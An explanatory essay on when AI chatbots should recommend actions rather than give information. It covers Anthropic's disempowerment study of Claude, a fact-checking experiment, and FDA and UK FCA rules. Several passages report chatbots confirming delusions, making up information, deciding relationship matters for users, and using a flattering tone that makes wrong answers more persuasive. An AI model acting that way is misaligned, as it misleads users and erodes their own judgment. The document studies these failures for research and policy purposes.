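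Under the study's definition, people are disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not really their own, or their actions do not fit their values. A conversation rarely reveals someone's real values, so the researchers measured the *potential* for each kind of harm on a scale from none to severe. The rates of moderate potential below come from a chart Anthropic published with the study.

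| Potential harm | What a severe case looks like | Severe | Moderate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The chatbot confirms a delusion or makes up information | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 245 |
| Distorted value judgments | The user systematically leaves moral judgments to the chatbot | 1 in 2,100 | 1 in 210 |
| Distorted actions | The user leaves many decisions to the chatbot in several areas of life | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 113 |

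The three categories roughly match the parts of advice. Distorted beliefs come from bad evidence or a bad assessment. A user who hands over value judgments lets the chatbot decide how bad each outcome would be, and one who hands over actions follows its recommendation. Handing over actions was the least common of the three at the severe level but the most common at the moderate level, where a typical user repeatedly asks the chatbot what to do about important decisions.

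Most conversations with Claude are about subjects such as software, where these problems rarely arise. In conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 8% showed at least moderate potential for one of the three harms. In a common pattern, the user asked what to say to a partner or an ex, and Claude wrote the full message, sometimes telling the user how many hours to wait before sending it. Users replied with words like "perfect". Some came back to say they regretted sending the message and that "it wasn't me".

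These users asked for an opinion, with questions such as "what should I do?" or "am I wrong?", and Anthropic described Claude as "obliging rather than redirecting". In the experiments with fact-checkers, by contrast, researchers decided who saw a verdict.

Some of the verdicts had little evidence behind them. When Claude distorted someone's beliefs, the most common subject was what another person was thinking or feeling. A chatbot that has read one partner's account of an argument may be able to list possible explanations for the other's behaviour, but neither it nor the user has enough information to conclude that the other partner is a narcissist.

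### What users' ratings and transcripts leave out

Claude's users can give a conversation a thumbs up or a thumbs down. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for harm received a larger share of thumbs up than average. The share fell below average when there were signs that users had acted against their own values, but stayed above average when there were signs that they had adopted a false belief, presumably because they did not know it was false.

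The helicopter pilots in the weather experiment also preferred the display that led to the worst routes. This is a bigger problem for chatbots, because developers use people's preferences to train them. They can train a chatbot to score well on a *preference model*, which predicts the answers people would favour.

Sharma and colleagues tested one such model on 360 invented conversations designed to lead a chatbot to decide for the user. For each conversation, they generated 32 answers and selected the one the preference model rated highest from larger and larger samples. If the preference model discouraged deciding for people, such answers should have become rarer as the samples grew, but their frequency did not change much. Anthropic had trained this preference model to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and that was not enough to discourage taking over the user's decision.

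The study's rates are rough. Claude Opus 4.5 rated the conversations, and on a test set more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, because a program that rated every conversation "mild" would miss by more than one level only on the severe ones. Small error rates can also distort the counts for rare categories. One in 6,000 is about 167 conversations per million. If the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 10,000 as severe, about 100 of those 167 would be mistakes.

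The study is also limited because it looks at one conversation at a time. Someone may follow the chatbot's advice, regret it and never mention it again, so the study probably undercounts actual harm. It found signs of distorted actions in 0.018% of conversations and none of distorted value judgments, but a person who has absorbed someone else's values may not notice. On the other hand, a transcript does not show whether the user had already talked to friends and wanted help only with the wording. Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring to an adviser is often reasonable, as patients do with doctors. To tell reasonable deference from harmful deference, researchers would have to ask people what they wanted before the conversation and what they thought of their decision months later.

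The share of rated conversations with at least moderate potential for harm rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers do not know why. People may have become more comfortable discussing personal problems with Claude, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

### Checking the wrong answers no more than the right ones

A user who doubts a chatbot can check its answer elsewhere in seconds. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) tested whether this is enough protection. They gave 199 people six factual questions, each with an answer from a chatbot built on GPT-4.1, and made three of the answers wrong. Participants could open a Google search with a button next to the chatbot or use any other source, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited.

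People relied on the chatbot even though they had access to search. Their odds of answering correctly were about eight times as high when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong. Whether people checked its answers depended mostly on who they were. Of the 199 people, 82 checked every answer on ordinary websites and 63 checked none. People were no more likely to check a wrong answer than a right one. Those who already trusted chatbots were less likely to look elsewhere.

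Visiting more ordinary websites did not predict better answers. This is probably partly because the researchers chose questions with misleading search results and made the chatbot give the most common wrong answer. When asked which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil, the chatbot answered Venezuela. The correct answer is Colombia, but a Wikipedia page also ranked Venezuela higher, so a person who checked there would have found the mistake confirmed.

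Yazan and colleagues suggest consulting other AI tools as a check, but the evidence for this is thin. People who generally used more AI sources were more accurate, though they were no more accurate on the questions where they used more than usual. They may just have been better at this kind of task.

The chatbot's tone also mattered. Half the participants used a version that opened with "Amazing question!" and included emojis. Their odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were about twice those of participants who used the neutral version, although overall accuracy did not differ significantly. Only seven people mentioned the chatbot's warmth when explaining how they decided whether to trust it. A chatbot's tone can therefore make its information more persuasive without any added evidence or recommendation.

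The experiment had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show how many people would have made the same mistakes alone. It also used questions with definite answers, whereas a user who wants to check advice on whether to leave a partner can't look up the answer and has to ask people who know the couple.

### Where developers draw the line

In August 2025 OpenAI said that when someone asks a question like "Should I break up with my boyfriend?", ChatGPT "shouldn't give you an answer" but should ask questions and help the person weigh the pros and cons. The company said this behaviour for "high-stakes personal decisions" would arrive soon. Later that month, in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), it acknowledged that people were using ChatGPT for "deeply personal decisions" as well as for searches and coding.

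Researchers at Anthropic applied a similar standard when they graded answers for the preference-model test. If a user asked Claude to make a value judgment, a direct answer counted as disempowering. Claude could avoid this by declining, referring the user back to their own values, or asking whether the user really wanted its view. The last option still lets people get a recommendation if they understand what they are asking for.

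The real conversations are the best available evidence on whether a model behaves this way, and in the worst cases Claude did not. A compliance rate can't be calculated from them, because the study rated each exchange as a whole, including what the user did, and did not count how often Claude answered a question it should have left to the user. OpenAI's announcement describes only how the company intends ChatGPT to behave. Testing whether it does would require asking it the boyfriend question in many forms, including a second request from a user who says the pros and cons did not help.

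Even a chatbot that complied fully would still have some influence through its choice of pros and cons. A tester would therefore have to check whether the list changes when the user describes the relationship in the same way but seems to hope for a different answer.

### When a list of facts leaves people worse off

Whether to call an ambulance is also a "high-stakes personal decision", and someone with a suspected brain haemorrhage could die if a chatbot responded by listing pros and cons. Sharma and colleagues make an exception for acute crises, in which they say a user's immediate safety should come before empowerment.

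The decision threshold explains why the two cases differ. Suppose a sudden severe headache has a 10% chance of being a haemorrhage. Someone who considers a missed haemorrhage 999 times as bad as a needless trip to hospital should go if the chance is above 0.1%. Someone who would struggle to pay for the trip might consider it only 99 times as bad, which raises the threshold to 1%. The 10% chance is above both thresholds, so a chatbot can recommend going without knowing which of them is asking. In the boyfriend case, two people in identical relationships may want opposite things, so the same recommendation would be wrong for one of them.

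The case for clear recommendations is strongest for people who have nobody else to ask. Someone with a doctor can take a list of possible conditions to an appointment and have the doctor choose among them, but someone without one has to choose alone. Participants in the Oxford-led experiment were bad at this. They also tended to underestimate how urgent their scenario was, so their usual mistake was to seek too little care.

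By a rough calculation, a chatbot's recommendation might raise the share of people who choose the right level of care from the 43% seen in the experiment to about 59%. This assumes that the chatbot is given all the facts and chooses correctly 64.7% of the time, as GPT-4o did with the full scenario. It also assumes that 75.6% of people follow the recommendation, as in the trial of personal advice, and that the rest still choose correctly 43% of the time.

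But the calculation assumes that the chatbot has the facts, and getting them is the hardest part. If the user leaves out the symptom that matters, the chatbot may firmly recommend rest to someone with a brain haemorrhage, while a list of possible causes that included "bleeding in the brain" might have alarmed them. People without a doctor are also the least likely to have a wrong recommendation corrected. Before telling them what to do, a chatbot should ask about the symptoms that would change its advice and say which new ones would mean they should go to hospital. It also has to find out what care they can reach, because they can't follow advice to "see your doctor tomorrow".

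## Laws that treat information and recommendations differently

Some laws already treat giving information differently from recommending an action. In the United States, whether a regulator has to review medical software can depend on how the software presents a recommendation to a doctor. In the United Kingdom, a firm needs a licence to tell a customer which investments to buy, but not to explain how investments work.

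### Four conditions for medical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software intended to help diagnose or treat disease. A developer may need the agency's clearance or approval before selling such software. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted some software that helps clinicians make decisions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), its current guidance on the exemption, explains the four conditions that the software must meet:

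1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals from laboratory tests and sensors such as heart monitors.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, and the developer does not intend the professional to rely primarily on the recommendation.

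The act uses "recommendation" broadly enough to cover a diagnosis, which is an assessment. It also allows exempt software to make recommendations as long as the doctor can see the basis for them, so it does not favour assistance that provides only evidence.

Two of the FDA's examples show how the fourth condition works. Both products search a database of clinical studies and rank treatments for a patient, one for cancer and the other for depression. The cancer product gives the doctor the full study reports and identifies the studies that best match the patient. The depression product does neither, so it is a device.

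The first condition can make the rules stricter for evidence than for judgment. Software that measures a suspicious spot on a scan is a device. But the FDA does not intend to enforce its device rules against software that proposes a diagnosis from a radiologist's written findings, if the software relies on clinical guidelines and a professional finalises the result. A doctor can compare that diagnosis with the written findings, whereas a wrong measurement could mislead everyone who reads the report.

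The exemption applies only to software for professionals. Software that gives the same recommendation to a patient is still a device, although the FDA chooses not to enforce its rules for some low-risk products.

### What changed in January 2026

Congress did not specify how many options the software had to offer, but the FDA's September 2022 guidance read the third condition as covering software that gave doctors options to choose from. Software failed the condition if it gave one specific diagnosis or treatment, calculated a patient's risk of a particular disease, or supported an urgent decision. The agency was concerned about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on suggestions from an automated system.

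Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics argued the act did not contain these limits. The Senate HELP Committee's *Letter to FDA on Clinical Decision Support* (2024) asked what evidence on automation bias the agency had reviewed. The current guidance cites one source on the subject, a 2004 aerospace conference paper about urgent decisions. The experiments with fact-checkers and medical students are more relevant, and their participants over-relied on AI when the decisions were not urgent.

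The FDA revised its guidance on 6 January 2026 and made a small correction on 29 January. Software that gives a single specific diagnosis or treatment still fails the third condition, but the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules if "only one option is clinically appropriate" and the software otherwise qualifies. Software for urgent uses still fails, now under the fourth condition, because a doctor in a hurry has no time to review the basis of a recommendation.

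This is weaker than an exemption because the software remains a device in law, and a future FDA could start enforcing the rules without an act of Congress. The policy can change quickly, as the revision shows. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the agency issued the revision without asking for public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size.

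### One product in three versions

Suppose a company sells doctors a tool that reads a patient's record and helps them manage high cholesterol. The tool meets the first, second and fourth conditions. The table shows how the FDA would probably treat three versions of it.

| What the doctor sees | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| The current treatment guideline | Exempt | Exempt |
| "12% risk of a heart attack or stroke within ten years" | Device | Device, but no enforcement intended |
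| "Prescribe atorvastatin" | Device | Device, with no enforcement intended if this is the only appropriate option |

The first version closely matches one of the FDA's examples of exempt software. The second resembles an FDA example of software that predicts future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. But the FDA would enforce its rules in full if the tool predicted the risk for the next 24 hours or used genetic data with no established relevance.

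The third version is the hardest to classify. If several cholesterol drugs suit the same patient, naming only one would not qualify. The developer is the first to decide whether a second option is appropriate, and has a commercial reason to decide that it is not. The FDA's own example is generous, since it includes software that names one antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotic use.

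Still, the idea behind the rule is sensible. If only one option is appropriate, as for the person with a sudden severe headache, the choice should not depend on how the patient weighs the possible harms. But two patients with a 12% risk of heart disease may differ on whether they want a daily pill.

In its 2022 guidance, the FDA treated a risk figure as strictly as a named drug, even though a risk figure lets the doctor and patient set their own threshold for acting on it. The FDA later relaxed its approach to risk figures, which made it easier for developers to offer an assessment without a recommendation.

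### Financial guidance and regulated advice in the UK

British financial law distinguishes guidance from advice mainly by whether it recommends a particular action. "Shares have usually grown faster than cash over 20 years" is guidance, which anyone can give. "Move your £10,000 into this fund" is advice, and a firm needs authorisation from the Financial Conduct Authority to give it. An authorised adviser has to check that the recommendation suits the customer, who can complain to the Financial Ombudsman if it does not.

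These checks protect people who get advice, but they also make it more expensive, and most people don't get any. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study of AI in consumer finance for the FCA, reports that only 9% of consumers use traditional advice and that £300 billion sits in low-interest accounts. Someone with savings in such an account can easily find out that other accounts pay more but still not know what to do.

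The government and the FCA created a middle category called targeted support, which began on 6 April 2026, according to Freeths' *Targeted support and the advice gap*. A firm with permission can make a suggestion designed for a group of customers with something in common. For example, a pension provider might suggest higher contributions to customers in their forties whose savings are low for their age.

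Investment International's *FCA confirms introduction of targeted support from spring 2026* (2025) reports that a firm needs reasonable grounds to expect that targeted support will leave the customer better off than no support would. This is a lower standard than finding the best option for one person, but it may do more good overall. Suppose full advice is worth £600 a year to each person who gets it, and a group suggestion is worth £200 a year to each person who follows it. If 9% of people get advice, the average gain across the population is £54 a year. Targeted support would match that if 27% of people followed a suggestion.

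Baxter (2025), in *FCA's targeted support rules set to take effect from April 2026*, reports an estimate that targeted support will have at least 18 million users within a decade. It is uncertain whether it will reach that many people. Only seven firms had applied by 26 March 2026, according to Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Rethinking investor engagement*, though applications had opened only that month.

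The FCA has also proposed a simplified form of full advice, as Transact's *FCA CP26/10* explains. If the proposal goes ahead, there will be several levels of help, each with its own rules, where there used to be one line between guidance and advice.

### Chatbots outside the boundary

If ChatGPT tells someone to move £10,000 into a particular fund, the FCA does not regard this as regulated advice. In its March 2026 report on the limits of its powers, the FCA says users of general-purpose language models have no access to the ombudsman or the scheme that compensates customers of failed firms. A model deployed specifically to give financial advice would probably need authorisation.

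The boundary for AI therefore depends more on what the product is for than on what it tells the user. A bank's chatbot might have to stop at general information, while a general-purpose chatbot could recommend a fund without anyone checking that it suits the customer. People who want a firm answer then have a reason to use the less supervised product. Fatchett argues in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* that the FCA's position "deserves serious scrutiny".

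The Mills Review found that about 26% of people trust general-purpose chatbots for financial advice. Mills warned that continuous recommendations that adapt to the user may start to look like regulated advice, according to Insurance Journal (2026). The review recommended that the FCA examine the effects of these models within three to six months, according to Skadden's *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026). It did not call for an immediate extension of the rules.

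The FCA is relying on disclaimers for now. In a speech on 19 October 2026, its chief data officer, Jessica Rusu, asked AI companies for "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" on financial answers, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026). Three days later, another official said the FCA would not advocate a change in the law, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026).

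Disclaimers could correct a common misunderstanding about how consumers are protected when they use AI for financial advice. EconoTimes reports that in an FCA survey of people aged 18 to 40 who invested or were considering it, 44% of the younger respondents wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information was regulated. In a larger survey, only 40% of consumers recognised that they would have no formal route to recourse if they took investment advice from a general-purpose chatbot.

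People can learn from a disclaimer that they will not get their money back, but the disclaimer does not improve the recommendation. It may not make them more careful either, since warnings did not prevent over-reliance in the Google DeepMind experiment.

### What stricter rules for recommendations achieve

Regulators cannot inspect every product that provides information about health or money. If they concentrate on recommendations, they can focus on the output most likely to determine what someone does. The helicopter experiment supports this approach, since a suggested route did more harm than a display of options. Stricter rules for recommendations also make someone responsible for the advice and let simpler reference tools reach users sooner.

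The drawback of these laws is that bad information can do as much damage as a bad recommendation. A doctor who sees an outdated dose in a guideline may prescribe it without being advised to. The FDA partly addresses this by expecting exempt software to use accurate, well-accepted sources that omit nothing important. The UK boundary gives no such protection to someone who asks a general-purpose chatbot about pensions and gets last year's rules.

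### Rewording a recommendation

A line between information and recommendations also gives companies a reason to change their wording. Under the 2022 guidance, a developer could replace "Prescribe atorvastatin" with a list that ranked atorvastatin above a similar drug, because the FDA accepts ranked lists under the third condition. If doctors nearly always pick the first item, the list changes the product's legal status but little else. The 2026 revision removes the incentive to add a second option when only one is appropriate, but the incentive remains in every other case.

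Softening the wording of a diagnosis does not always keep software from being classed as a medical device. The FDA gives one example of software that diagnoses an irregular heartbeat from five consecutive intervals between beats, and a companion example in which the software reports only a "possible" irregularity and suggests further tests. Both are devices because both analyse a pattern from a heart monitor. A rule about inputs is harder to evade than one about phrasing, but it is a weaker guide to how the output will affect a doctor.

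The British distinction between information and advice has a similar weakness. "People in your position often move this money into a fund" is worded as a fact, but many customers would take it as advice. A language model can easily produce such sentences.

Regulators could test the effect of the wording by showing one group of doctors a single drug and another group a ranked list with that drug at the top. If 92% of the first group and 90% of the second prescribed the drug, the list should count as a recommendation of it.

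### Can a doctor review a language model's answer?

The fourth condition suits software that applies a published rule. The FDA wants doctors to receive a plain description of how the developer built and tested the software, which data it used, and how its logic applied to the patient. A cholesterol calculator with four inputs can meet that standard. Even before chatbots became common, Evans and Ossorio (2018), in *The Challenge of Regulating Clinical Decision Support Software After 21st Century Cures*, asked whether decision software could provide explanations of its output that a doctor would understand.

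This is harder with a language model. Its developer cannot summarise a vast set of training documents in a way that shows whether they represent a particular patient. A clinical study of its advice on cholesterol gives little evidence about its advice on epilepsy. The reasons it gives for an answer may also differ from what produced the answer. The FDA's guidance mentions AI as one possible method, but none of its examples is a chatbot.

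However, a doctor may not need to know how the model works. If it recommends atorvastatin and quotes the relevant guideline, the doctor can check that the quotation is genuine and that the patient meets the criteria. This review is realistic when the recommendation follows from one short source, but much less so when it draws on 15 studies, because the doctor would have to read them all and notice if an important one was missing.

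Time is another obstacle. Suppose a doctor sees 20 patients a day and spends three minutes checking each recommendation, or an hour in total. If the model is wrong 5% of the time, a doctor who catches every error finds an average of one per hour of checking. If it is wrong 1% of the time, finding each error takes an average of five hours. As models improve, checking every recommendation becomes harder to justify, which makes it easier to skip.

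The FDA says developers may in some cases need to test whether users can review the basis of a recommendation. In a demanding version of that test, developers would mix wrong recommendations with right ones, give doctors their normal time, and count how many errors they catch. A product could provide every source and still do badly on this test. The act refers to what the software is intended to enable, so it is unclear whether the FDA could reject a product because doctors did not review its answers in practice.
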